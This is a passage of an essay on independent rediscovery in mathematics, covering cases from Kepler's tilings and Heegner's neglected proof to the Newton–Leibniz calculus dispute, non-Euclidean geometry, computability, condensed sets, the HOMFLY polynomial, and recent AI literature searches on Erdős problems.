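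Johannes Kepler classified the tilings in 1619. According to Whitty, Paul Robin classified them again in 1887, the Scottish mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905, and the Italian entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907. Whitty thinks they had different interests, perhaps philosophy, chemistry and biology. They may also have found it easier to do the work than to find out that someone had already done it. The classification takes patience but no theory, and Kepler published his in a book mostly about musical harmony and the motions of the planets, where someone interested in tilings would have no reason to look.

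### Heegner, Baker and Stark

Some results are neglected even though the mathematicians concerned know of them. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If one allows √−5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. A system's class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and it is 1 when factorisation is unique. Gauss's work of 1801 suggested that exactly nine of the systems formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the fractions have class number 1. They come from √−1, √−2, √−3, √−7, √−11, √−19, √−43, √−67 and √−163. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there could be at most one more.

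In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin who also worked on radio engineering, published a proof that there is no tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one. The paper appeared in German in a leading journal, but it was hard to follow and relied on statements in an old algebra textbook by Heinrich Weber, some of which Weber had not proved. Specialists decided that the proof had a gap and ignored it. Heegner died in 1965.

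Within about two years of Heegner's death, there were two accepted proofs of his theorem. Alan Baker, in Cambridge, obtained one from his new theory of how close certain combinations of logarithms can come to zero. Harold Stark, an American, used modular functions, as Heegner had. Stark then reexamined Heegner's paper and reported in 1969 that the supposed gap was easy to fill.

Much of Baker's approach had also been known for a long time. Alexander Gelfond and Yuri Linnik had shown in the late 1940s that a strong enough result about three logarithms would settle the question, and Baker's theorem supplied it. Stark later pointed out that a result about two logarithms would have been enough, and Gelfond had already proved one. There could therefore have been two proofs by 1952, but none was accepted until the mid-1960s.

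Heegner's correct proof came about fourteen years before anyone else's, but it was neglected, so mathematicians could use the result no sooner than they would have without him. The field also went without his method until Bryan Birch took it up in the late 1960s. The special points on elliptic curves that Heegner had constructed, now called Heegner points, became a central tool in the 1980s.

### One process under many names

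Different fields can hide results from one another as effectively as different languages. In a branching process, each individual independently leaves some random number of offspring, who do the same in turn, and one asks whether the line dies out. The chance of extinction, q, satisfies an equation, because the line dies out exactly when every child's line does. Suppose each individual has no children with probability 1/4 and two with probability 3/4. Then

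q = 1/4 + (3/4)q²,

which has the solutions 1/3 and 1. The smaller one is correct, so two lines in three survive forever. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé stated the general rule in 1845 while thinking about the disappearance of family names. Francis Galton and Henry Watson took up the same question in the 1870s without knowing this. Watson noticed the solution 1, which is always there, and wrongly concluded that every family must eventually die out.

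In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury count at least six rediscoveries of the branching process since the mid-nineteenth century. Their survey also covers chain reactions in chemistry and nuclear physics, electron multipliers and the growth of polymers, where a neutron, an electron or a molecule takes the place of a parent. A physicist studying neutrons was unlikely to look for earlier work in studies of surnames.

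In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule wanted to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species and most contain few. He assumed that each species gives rise to new species at a rate s and each genus to new genera at a rate g. The number of genera then grows exponentially, so most are young, and the share older than t is e^(−gt). A genus of age t has about e^(st) species, so the share of genera with more than n species is about n^(−g/s). If g is half of s, which fits Yule's data, about a tenth of genera have more than a hundred species.

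Herbert Simon later modelled how often words occur in a book. In his model, each word added is either one not yet used or a repeat, chosen in proportion to how often it has already appeared. Simkin and Roychowdhury show that this is Yule's model, changed only so that new genera arise in proportion to the number of species. Simon's version reappeared in 1992, and again in 1999, when Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert used it for networks and called it preferential attachment. Derek de Solla Price found in 1965 that scientific citations follow the same kind of law, and in 1976 he applied Simon's model to them. Two other researchers rediscovered his law of citations in 1997 and 1998. In 1907 Andrei Markov studied drawing balls from an urn and returning each with another of the same colour. Eggenberger and Pólya reinvented this scheme in 1923, and it now bears Pólya's name.

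These people were all building models for their own data, not trying to settle a known conjecture, and they arrived at the same mathematics because their data were similar. Stephenson and Macomber (2026), in *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*, make the broader claim that between six and twelve fields derived corresponding ways to detect when a system is close to a sudden change. They found few citations between those fields from 1987 to 2010. But they count two measures as corresponding if both identify the same states as critical, even where nobody can convert one measure into the other, so their cases are much looser matches than Yule's and Simon's.

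### How many open problems are already solved

Until recently nobody could search thoroughly enough to say how often a problem listed as open has a forgotten solution. The problems of Paul Erdős have made a test possible. He posed well over a thousand questions throughout his papers and letters, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website that marks each as open or solved. On the site, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

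Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research system built on Google DeepMind's Gemini model on the 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős Problems website in early December 2025. The system flagged 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians were able to judge 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, usually because of an ambiguous definition or a mistake in the problem's statement. Of the remaining 13, five appeared to be new and eight already had solutions in the literature.

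The system found the published solution in five of the eight cases. In the other three it produced its own argument, and the human checkers later found an earlier one. Problem 397 asks whether products of central binomial coefficients can be equal in only finitely many ways. The m-th such coefficient is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The system gave a formula that produces infinitely many equal products. In the simplest case, the 3rd, 4th and 50th coefficients have the same product as the 2nd, 6th and 49th. Essentially the same question had been used in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a commenter on an online forum had complained that it was "too easy".

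Other solutions had also been overlooked. Problem 1089 was answered by a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked. Carl Darby and Rene Schipperus independently solved Problem 591. Darby never published his solution, and Schipperus published a stronger result only about a decade after a paper had mentioned both. Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős himself had proved with Donald Newman in 1977, before he posed the question. Kevin Barreto, a student, didn't know this when he posted an AI system's solution on Christmas morning in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that another user pointed out the old paper a few hours later.

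Eight out of 700 is 1.1%. Quanta Magazine reports four new solutions and nine old ones from the study, which would make it 1.3%, perhaps because one more solution has since proved to be old. During the study, Feng and colleagues had already cut their count of apparently new solutions from nine to five by searching further. They describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty.

The true share of open problems with a solution already in the literature must be higher. The system gave no usable answer to 488 of the 700 problems, so it could have missed old solutions to those. Earlier searches had also removed some of the easier cases. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model found published solutions to ten problems that the site had listed as open. Together, the two searches show that at least 18 of roughly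 700 problems, about 2.5%, had already been solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 77 problems for which a community register recorded an AI-assisted literature search by the end of June 2026. Some of those searches found only partial results. If half found a complete solution, the share would be above 5%.

The same register lists 57 problems on which AI systems did the work largely alone and no comparable earlier result has been found, and 24 on which one was found afterwards. The categories overlap and include partial and unverified results, but the figures suggest that about three in ten of these apparent discoveries were repeats. In Hagstrom's survey of scientists, the rate was a few per cent for each project. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the solutions being so simple that they would not have attracted attention if people had found them. They think it highly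 plausible that mathematicians had also found the remaining solutions, perhaps as special cases of larger theorems, and hadn't thought them worth publishing.

These figures describe one unusual collection. Erdős asked questions faster than anyone could answer them, and many concern small points that few people ever studied. Terence Tao has warned that a problem open for fifty years may never have had anyone working on it, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports. The share of famous conjectures with forgotten proofs is probably close to zero, since any specialist would have heard of them. But answers are also overlooked outside Erdős's problems. *OpenFrontiers*, a 2026 collection of open problems, dropped one from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of questions about groups, because its compilers found the answer in the literature.

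It is harder to say whether the three solutions the system worked out itself count as independent rediscoveries. Feng and colleagues checked its logs to make sure it had not looked up the earlier solutions, but it could have learned them in training. They suspect this for Problem 1089, where it repeatedly mentioned a sequel to the 1981 paper. Bubeck and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a coding problem that had interested them for years and it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same bound, with exactly the same proof, almost three years earlier. Such cases still show that a problem had already been solved, but they are poor evidence that two minds would reach the same solution independently.

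### Whether better search will end rediscovery

Mathematicians have always searched the literature by guessing which words an earlier author used. Language models can start from the statement itself, which helps when the earlier work uses different terms or another language. Among the ten solutions that GPT-5 found, the one to Problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that never mentions Erdős and proves a more general result in a different vocabulary. The solution to Problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in a 1959 paper in German, which the model translated. One of the mathematicians who ran the search had spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before he found that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in a paper called *On a problem of P. Erdős*.

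A search that finds nothing is also useful. Bloom, Tao and others began to post failed searches on the site, and Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. The two studies allow a rough estimate of how reliable such a search is. The GPT-5 search covered every problem then marked open and found ten old solutions. The Gemini study found eight more, all for problems numbered low enough to have been on the site by the end of October 2025. If those problems were there when GPT-5 searched, it found at most ten of eighteen solutions, or 56%. If 5% of open problems have a published solution and a search finds 56% of those, a failed search lowers the chance that a solution exists from 5% to about 2.3%. That helps someone deciding whether to spend a month on a problem, but it doesn't rule out a published solution.

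Better search should mostly reduce the repeats that come decades later. It can't find results that nobody wrote down, and Darby's proof would have been lost if others had not mentioned it. Search would not have helped Heegner either, because his critics had his paper and thought it was wrong. Nor can it prevent simultaneous proofs. Levin's theorem was not in any library in 1971, and in 1987 Immerman and Szelepcsényi would have found their problem still open, even with a perfect search, until the first of them published.

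Rediscoveries may not become rarer if proofs become easier to produce faster than they become easier to check. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their work was finding out whether somebody had already published the proofs, rather than verifying them. The case of Alon's proof shows that searching has to be a deliberate step, since a fresh copy of GPT-5 did cite his paper when someone later asked what it knew about the question.

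Definitions are harder to search for than theorems because there is no statement to look up. But Gowers writes in the same volume that when he suspects a definition he has come up with is already in the literature, a language model can often help him find it.

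## Calculus, non-Euclidean geometry and other theories found more than once

If definitions are hard to look up, mathematicians should reinvent them fairly often, and several famous cases of independent discovery involve whole theories. Calculus is the best known, and non-Euclidean geometry and the theory of computation are others. These cases are evidence against the claim that people seldom duplicate frameworks. The strength of that evidence depends on what each discoverer was trying to find out, what they defined to do so, and whether the definitions agree.

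### Calculus

Seventeenth-century mathematicians were working on two old problems about curves. One was to find the tangent at a given point, the straight line that runs in the curve's direction there. The other was to find the area under a curve, which they called quadrature. By the 1660s Pierre de Fermat, René-François de Sluse, Isaac Barrow and others had rules for the tangents of many curves, but most of these rules worked only on equations without fractions or roots. Other equations had to be cleared of them first, which could make the equations very long. Areas were harder to find because almost every curve needed its own method.

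Isaac Newton took up both problems as a student at Cambridge, where he taught himself from recent books. The most important of them, according to Guicciardini (2016), in *The Mathematical Work of Isaac Newton*, was René Descartes's *Géométrie*. Newton thought of a curve's two coordinates as distances that two moving bodies cover. In a paper that the Newton Project, an online edition of his manuscripts, has transcribed, the bodies travel distances x and y with velocities p and q, and in one moment o they cover "infinitely little" lines po and qo. His example is the curve

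rx + x² − y² = 0,

where r is a fixed number. A moment later the distances are x + po and y + qo, and they still satisfy the equation. Substituting them, subtracting the original equation and dividing by o leaves

rp + 2xp − 2yq + (p² − q²)o = 0.

Because o is infinitely small, the last term can be dropped. The ratio of the velocities is then q/p = (r + 2x)/2y, which is the slope of the tangent.

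Newton later called these velocities fluxions. They also give a way to find areas. If x grows at speed 1, the area under a curve grows at speed y, because in each moment it gains a thin strip of height y. Finding an area therefore means finding a quantity from its known velocity, which is the tangent problem in reverse. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus. Newton had it by the spring of 1665, according to the biographer Richard Westfall, quoted in a review of *Isaac Newton on Mathematical Certainty and Method* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Newton collected his results in *The October 1666 Tract on Fluxions*, which he did not print.

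Gottfried Leibniz reached the same theorem from sums of numbers. In 1672, soon after he arrived in Paris, Christiaan Huygens asked him for the sum of 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + …, whose denominators are 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. Leibniz noticed that the n-th term equals 2/n − 2/(n + 1), so nearly everything cancels and the total approaches 2. He applied this idea of summing differences to curves by cutting them into infinitely many steps, in each of which x changes by a tiny difference dx and y by dy. The area is the sum of the strips y dx, which he wrote with a long S, ∫. His notes from the autumn of 1675 already use both d and ∫. He found rules for them, including d(xy) = x dy + y dx. For Newton's curve, his rules give r dx + 2x dx = 2y dy at once, and so the same slope.

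Leibniz published his rules for differences in 1684. According to The Garden of Archimedes, an Italian mathematics museum, his examples include the path of a refracted ray of light and a curve to be found from its tangents. His title described a method that neither fractions nor roots would obstruct. Newton recalled, in a draft the Newton Project has put online as *Origin of Commercium Epistolicum*, that he had told Leibniz much the same in a letter of 24 October 1676, writing that his own analysis did not stop at "surds", meaning roots. Both men had removed a defect that everyone using the older rules kept running into.

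### What the priority dispute settled

Newton's friends later used that letter as evidence that Leibniz had learned the calculus from him. But Newton had stated the foundation of his method in it only as a scrambled sentence, which hid it from Leibniz but could later prove that Newton had known it. An earlier letter, of June 1676, was mostly about infinite series. When Leibniz visited London that October, he also saw one of Newton's manuscripts, and his notes from it also concern series. By then he had been using ∫ and dx for a year. Guicciardini (2017), in *The Newton–Leibniz Calculus Controversy, 1708–1730*, reports that historians who have studied the manuscripts agree that Newton found his method first, in the mid-1660s, that Leibniz found his independently between 1672 and 1676, and that Leibniz published first.

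The people who argued at the time about who invented calculus did not have Leibniz's notes. In 1708 John Keill, a Scottish mathematician at Oxford, wrote that Leibniz had published Newton's arithmetic of fluxions "having changed the name and the symbolism". Leibniz, a fellow of the Royal Society, asked it to protect him. In March 1712 the Society appointed a committee, which had a report drafted within fifty days. Newton, the Society's president, guided the committee in secret, chose the extracts from the letters and wrote the footnotes. The committee declared Newton the first inventor and strongly hinted that Leibniz had taken the method from him.

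Neither Newton nor the committee thought it mattered whether Leibniz had found calculus independently. In his draft Newton wrote that "second Inventors have no right", and that the committee had considered the proper question to be who came first. In another draft, which Cambridge Digital Library has put online, he admitted that in 1700 Leibniz had claimed only that each of them "had found the method apart". The dispute therefore settled who was first, which hardly anyone doubts now, but did not establish whether the two men had discovered calculus independently.

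The two men also disagreed about what they had discovered. The committee called Leibniz's method "one and the same" with Newton's except for its name and notation. Yet Newton, as Guicciardini shows, regarded the rules for tangents as more or less the property of earlier mathematicians. He was proudest of his rules for finding areas with infinite series. For example, the upper half of a circle of radius 1 is the curve y = √(1 − x²), which equals the series

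1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − x⁶/16 − …

Integrating term by term from x = 0 to x = 1/2 gives an area of 1/2 − 1/48 − 1/1280 − 1/14336 − …, or about 0.4783. This region consists of a twelfth of the full disc and a triangle of area √3/8, so these four terms give π as 3.1417.

Leibniz replied that series were a useful discovery but had nothing to do with the differential calculus. He saw his discovery as a notation with fixed rules that let people solve a class of problems by manipulating symbols. In 1713 his ally Johann Bernoulli went further. He pointed out that the dots Newton used to mark fluxions appear nowhere in the *Principia* of 1687, despite many occasions to use them, and concluded that Newton had found the method after 1684. Newton answered that one could teach fluxions without the dots, and that he had done so. Bernoulli had treated the notation as if it were the method, an easy mistake to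 make about a framework because so much of it is notation.

Guicciardini (1999), in *Leibniz*, a chapter on Leibniz's response to the *Principia*, concludes that people could and did translate Newton's and Leibniz's rules into each other. The two men used the rules for different purposes. They independently found the rules for tangents and their link with areas, which are the core of what students learn as calculus today. Most historians would now say, fairly, that neither man discovered the whole of calculus, since earlier and later mathematicians also built parts of it.

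Whitty suggests viewing independent discovery as what Brian Blank calls "convergence", in which researchers start in different directions and meet. Newton started from motion and Leibniz from sums, but both were led to calculus by the older problems of tangents and areas, which a great many people were working on.

Newton discovered the calculus first, but for a long time this did little for other mathematicians. He showed letters and manuscripts to a small circle, but his method first appeared in print in 1693, in a volume of John Wallis's works, and his own treatise on quadratures followed in 1704. People learned the differential calculus from Leibniz in 1684, and would have done so even if Newton had never worked on it. Without Leibniz, they would probably have waited about nine years longer, and perhaps more, since nobody knows what Newton would have published without a rival. British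 mathematicians relied on Leibniz too. The Scottish mathematician John Craig visited Newton at Cambridge in 1685, and that year he published a short treatise on areas in Leibniz's notation.

### Non-Euclidean geometry

Around 300 BC Euclid based his geometry on a few assumptions, most as simple as that one can draw a straight line between two points. The fifth is more complicated. If a line crosses two others so that the inner angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines meet on that side. Given the other assumptions, this is equivalent to there being exactly one parallel to a line through any point not on it. For about two thousand years mathematicians thought this "parallel postulate" must follow from the rest, and Greek, Islamic and European authors all published proofs. Every proof turned out to assume something equivalent to the postulate.

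A common way to try to prove the parallel postulate was to suppose it false and look for a contradiction. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri, an Italian Jesuit, derived dozens of theorems this way. He found no real contradiction, but he rejected the results as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. In the 1760s Johann Heinrich Lambert, a Swiss polymath, found that if the postulate were false, the angles of a triangle would add up to less than 180°, by an amount proportional to the triangle's area. Someone who stopped expecting a contradiction could read these theorems as the start of a new geometry.

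Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out a non-Euclidean geometry by the 1820s at the latest, but he told only friends because he feared an uproar. János Bolyai, a young Hungarian officer in the Austrian army, wrote to his father in 1823 that he had created a new world out of nothing. His father, Farkas, a mathematician who had wasted years on the parallel postulate himself, urged him to publish quickly, saying that ideas, like violets in spring, come up in many places at once. János's work appeared in 1832 as an appendix to one of his father's textbooks. Nikolai Lobachevsky had lectured on the same geometry in Kazan, in Russia, in 1826 and published it in a local journal in 1829. Two Germans had also made partial progress. Ferdinand Schweikart, a professor of law, sent Gauss a page about such a geometry in 1818, and his nephew Franz Taurinus published some of its formulas in 1826, though Taurinus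 still believed that Euclid's geometry was the true one.

Bolyai and Lobachevsky defined parallels in the same way. Take a point at distance p from a line and drop a perpendicular from the point to the line. Now rotate a second line about the point, away from the perpendicular, until it first fails to meet the original line. If Euclid was right, this happens at an angle of exactly 90°. If not, it happens at a smaller angle Π(p), and then infinitely many lines through the point miss the original line. Both men proved that

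tan(Π(p)/2) = e^(−p/k),

where k is a length that the other assumptions do not determine. At a distance of k the angle is about 40°. At a hundredth of k it is 89.4°, so the new geometry looks almost like Euclid's at small distances, which is why nobody would have noticed it with a ruler.

Bolyai's and Lobachevsky's proofs are alike. Both considered a sphere that passes through a fixed point while its centre moves infinitely far away. In Euclid's geometry the sphere flattens into a plane. In their new geometry it becomes a curved surface on which Euclid's plane geometry holds exactly, so they could use ordinary trigonometry there to work out the trigonometry of the surrounding space.

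It was easy to see that János Bolyai and Lobachevsky had found the same geometry because anyone could compare their formulas line by line, which is impossible for most theories. When Farkas Bolyai sent Gauss his son János's appendix, Gauss replied that he could not praise it without praising himself, since it agreed with his own thoughts of the past thirty years or more. János took this badly. Gauss read Lobachevsky's short German account of 1840 with approval, and János read it in 1848.

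The case that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky discovered non-Euclidean geometry independently is good, but it is weakened by their connections to Gauss. Bolyai's father, Farkas, had been Gauss's friend at university, and Lobachevsky's teacher in Kazan, Martin Bartels, had known Gauss as a boy. Historians have found no sign that Gauss passed any results to Farkas or Bartels. He might have told them that he doubted the parallel postulate, though, and a hint that Gauss had given up on proving it might have helped people who had spent years trying.

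Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky all found a non-Euclidean geometry and no contradiction in it, but none of them proved that there was none. Work that the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami published in 1868 provided the way to prove it. In one of his models, "points" are the points inside a circle and "lines" are the circle's chords. Given a chord and a point off it, many other chords pass through the point without meeting the first, so the parallel postulate fails. With a suitable way of measuring distance, all of Euclid's other assumptions hold. A contradiction in the new geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in ordinary geometry, so the parallel postulate does not follow from the other assumptions.

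Work on the parallel postulate began with a conjecture and produced a new framework. Whether the postulate follows from Euclid's other assumptions was a precise question that every geometer knew, and the field had tried to answer it for two thousand years. It does not follow, and showing this required developing in detail a geometry in which the postulate fails.

If any one of Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky had not worked on non-Euclidean geometry, its development would have been much the same, since few people read Bolyai or Lobachevsky in their lifetimes. Interest grew in the 1860s, when Gauss's letters on the subject appeared in print after his death, followed by French translations of Bolyai and Lobachevsky.

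### The real numbers

For two centuries calculus relied on a notion of number that nobody had defined. Its theorems assume, for instance, that a continuous curve that starts below a horizontal line and ends above it must cross the line. This is false if the only numbers are fractions. The curve y = x² − 2 is below zero at x = 1 and above it at x = 2, but no fraction has 2 as its square, so the curve would never equal zero.

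Richard Dedekind was troubled by the lack of a rigorous definition of the real numbers when he had to teach calculus in Zurich, and in November 1858 he found one. He defined a real number as a cut, a division of all the fractions into a lower and an upper class. The square root of 2 is the cut whose upper class contains the positive fractions with squares above 2. He did not publish this until 1872, the year Georg Cantor independently published a different definition. Eduard Heine also published a definition that year, but he took it from Cantor. Cantor's definition starts from a sequence of fractions whose terms get as close to one another as one likes, such as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on. Two sequences define the same number if the difference between them shrinks to zero. Charles Méray had published much the same idea in 1869, and Karl Weierstrass had been teaching a third definition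 in his lectures in Berlin.

One can convert a cut into a sequence and a sequence into a cut. The largest number in a cut's lower class with one decimal place, the largest with two, and so on form a sequence. To convert a sequence into a cut, one puts a fraction in the lower class if, from some point on, every term exceeds it by at least some fixed amount. A later theorem explains why such conversions always work. Any two number systems that have no gaps, and in which one can add, multiply and compare in the usual way, are identical except for the names of their members. Once mathematicians had agreed on the properties real numbers must have, every successful construction was therefore bound to produce the same system.

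### Computability and complexity

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of elementary logic is true under every interpretation. If someone wrote down such a procedure, others would recognise it, but proving that none existed required an exact definition of a procedure.

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, and Alan Turing, at Cambridge, each defined what counts as a procedure and proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Church defined a procedure as anything that could be expressed in his lambda calculus, which calculates by substituting expressions into other expressions according to fixed rules. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. He had finished his main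 argument when Church's paper reached Cambridge in the spring of 1936. In New York, Emil Post imagined a worker who moves along a row of boxes and can mark a box, erase the mark, or check whether it is there. Post's version is almost the same as Turing's, though he knew only of Church's work.

Turing added an appendix sketching a proof that his definition and Church's include the same functions. A machine can carry out Church's substitutions one after another, and an expression in the lambda calculus can represent a machine's tape and update it. Other definitions from the time proved equivalent too, which persuaded most logicians that these definitions captured the everyday idea of a mechanical procedure.

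One of Lipton's readers pointed out that Hilbert's question dated from 1928 but could not have been answered before 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers. Both solutions needed something similar, a procedure that works on descriptions of procedures. At least two people found the answer separately in 1936. Post's notes suggest that it could have come sooner, since he had worked out part of the theory by himself in the early 1920s but did not publish it.

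In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin separately used Turing's idea of a universal machine, which can run any program, to define an object's complexity as, in essence, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each started from a different question. Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence of symbols would continue, and in 1960 he proposed giving more weight to continuations that a short program could produce. Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in a single object, since the existing theory covered only the average over many possible messages. He published his definition in 1965. Chaitin, a student in New York, asked how long a program must be to print a given string of digits and what makes a string look random. His first paper on this came out in 1966.

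A short program can print a million digits in the pattern 010101…, but most strings cannot be shortened much. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed that much.

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which depends on the programming language by at most a constant. If an interpreter for a second language can be written in the first using c digits, then a string's complexity in the first language is at most c more than in the second, however long the string is. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov each proved this, and it also shows that their definitions and Chaitin's agree up to a constant. Kolmogorov acknowledged Solomonoff's priority when he learned of it. This is a much clearer convergence than calculus, because Solomonoff was asking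 about prediction, Kolmogorov about information and Chaitin about program length, and all three used the universal machine.

### Condensed and pyknotic sets

A recent pair of independent discoveries concerns the foundations of algebra with a notion of nearness. A topological group is a group in which it makes sense to say that one element is close to another. The real numbers under addition are an example, and so are the same numbers treated as isolated, so that no two are ever close. The map from the second group to the first that sends every number to itself is a one-to-one correspondence. In ordinary algebra this would make the two groups the same. Here they differ, yet the quotient of the usual real numbers by the image of the isolated ones has only one element, so it does not show the difference. Many standard methods of algebra stop working for this reason.

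Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze repaired this in nearly the same way as Clark Barwick and Peter Haine. One can describe a space by listing all the continuous maps into it from every compact space (roughly, one of limited extent with no points missing at its edges, such as a line segment with both ends). The new objects are such lists that satisfy certain rules about fitting maps together. In the example, a line segment has many continuous maps into the usual real numbers, but only constant maps into the isolated ones. The quotient still has only one element, but its list of maps from the segment is nontrivial, so the difference is preserved.

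Clausen and Scholze called their objects condensed sets. Barwick and Haine (2019), in *Pyknotic objects, I. Basic notions*, chose a name from the Greek word for dense or compact. They write that, while developing their ideas, they learned that Clausen and Scholze "have independently been studying essentially the same notion". Barwick and Haine wanted to extend a theorem of Scholze and Bhargav Bhatt about number systems that have their own notion of nearness, and Scholze's lecture notes appeared while they were preparing the paper.

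The two definitions differ in set theory. The definition of pyknotic sets assumes a "strongly inaccessible" infinity, one so large that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists, whereas condensed sets require only those axioms. The condensed sets at one level of size lie within the pyknotic sets of the next, which in turn lie within the next level's condensed sets. A space of two points that nothing can separate is pyknotic but not condensed. Including such objects makes the collection of pyknotic sets better behaved as a whole. Barwick and Haine expect that the pyknotic sets in serious applications will usually be condensed as well.

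Both pairs started from Bhatt and Scholze's work on a new kind of topology for algebraic geometry. Applying it to the simplest possible case gives pyknotic sets. The topology was public, so both groups could use it, but Scholze belonged to one of them. The pairs were also in touch by email, and Barwick and Haine acknowledge a large intellectual debt to the other pair. They add that Clausen had understood the importance of condensed objects for many years before they began their own work. If so, their work did not make the discovery happen sooner, though it may have led to the earlier publication of one version. The long delay, as with Newton, was between one man's insight and its appearance in print.

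### The HOMFLY polynomial

The trigger is easier to see in the four announcements of the HOMFLY polynomial in 1984 than in any of these cases. The problem was to tell knots apart. A knot is a closed loop in space, and a link consists of one or more loops. Drawings of the same link can look completely different. One way to prove that two drawings show different links is to compute a polynomial for each that depends only on the link, and show that the two polynomials differ.

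James Alexander had found such a polynomial in the 1920s. John Conway later showed that one can calculate it, in a suitable form, from a simple rule. Take three drawings with arrows along the loops that are identical except at one spot, where the first, L₊, has a crossing of one kind, the second, L₋, has the opposite crossing, and in the third, L₀, the strands pass without crossing. Then

A(L₊) − A(L₋) + (t^(1/2) − t^(−1/2)) A(L₀) = 0.

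In 1984 Vaughan Jones, who was working on algebras of operators, a subject that had seemed remote from knots, found a second polynomial. His paper, Jones (1985), in *A Polynomial Invariant for Knots via von Neumann Algebras*, came out in the following January. It satisfies

tV(L₊) − t^(−1)V(L₋) + (t^(1/2) − t^(−1/2)) V(L₀) = 0.

The two rules differ only in the coefficients of the first two terms. W. B. R. Lickorish and Kenneth Millett wrote in *A Polynomial Invariant of Oriented Links* that the resemblance was "too great to be a unique coincidence". The obvious thing to try was a rule with three independent letters:

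xP(L₊) + yP(L₋) + zP(L₀) = 0, with P = 1 for a plain loop.

One can calculate with this rule straight away. Draw a plain loop with a single twist in it, so that it crosses itself once. Reversing the crossing still leaves a plain loop, and removing it leaves two separate loops. The rule becomes x + y + zP = 0, so two separate loops have P = −(x + y)/z. Applying the rule to two linked loops, and then to the simplest true knot, the trefoil, gives

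P = x^(−2)z² − 2x^(−1)y − x^(−2)y².

For the trefoil's mirror image, x and y change places, and the result is different. Alexander's polynomial is the same for both.

The hard part was to prove that the answer does not depend on which crossings one changes first. *A New Polynomial Invariant of Knots and Links* (Freyd, Yetter et al., 1985) describes four ways to do it. Jim Hoste worked with drawings and argued by induction on the number of crossings, as did Lickorish and Millett. They checked that the answer does not change under three moves. Kurt Reidemeister had proved in the 1920s, as had Alexander and his student Garland Briggs independently, that these moves are enough to turn any drawing of a link into any other drawing of the same link. Peter Freyd and David Yetter turned links into strings of symbols and listed rules for simplifying them, which left 21 cases to check. Adrian Ocneanu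 used algebras closer to those in which Jones had found his polynomial.

The four polynomials had to be the same, because the three-letter rule and the value 1 for a plain loop determine P for every link, if a consistent P exists.

One reader of Lipton's blog thought that mathematicians could easily have found this polynomial in the 1960s, since its rule uses nothing newer. But they had no reason to look for it. One polynomial with such a rule seemed a curiosity until Jones found a second, which suggested a family. He told people about his polynomial before his paper appeared. Freyd and colleagues thank him for communicating his results, and all four papers had arrived about three months before his was printed.

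The HOMFLY polynomial would have been found at the same time without any one of the four groups. A fifth group, Przytycki and Traczyk, announced it from Poland in January 1985. *HOMFLY*, a page from Pitzer College, where Hoste taught, attributes the slow arrival of their news to martial law, though the Polish government had formally lifted it in July 1983. Jones was much harder to replace, because his discovery came from a subject that knot theorists were not following, and nobody else is known to have been close to making it.

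### Needs, requirements and unpublished work

Most of these frameworks answered a need that the field already felt. Mathematicians had long complained that tangents were hard to calculate, that nobody could prove the parallel postulate, and that the theory of limits lacked a proper theory of numbers. Each framework was therefore like the solution to a conjecture, except that nobody could have said in advance what form it would take. For the HOMFLY polynomial, Jones's polynomial had made the last step obvious. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin had no such common question, so their agreement on how to define algorithmic complexity is the best evidence here that people can arrive at the same definition while working on different questions.

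Two people who need the same thing may still produce incompatible versions of it. How closely the versions agree seems to depend on how much the need constrains them. The requirements for the real numbers and for the three-letter rule can each be met in only one way, and the definitions of computability matched exactly. Condensed and pyknotic sets differ in their choice of set theory, which was left open. For calculus, almost everything was open except the answers to particular problems about curves, so Newton and Leibniz could agree on every slope and area and still dispute what they had found.

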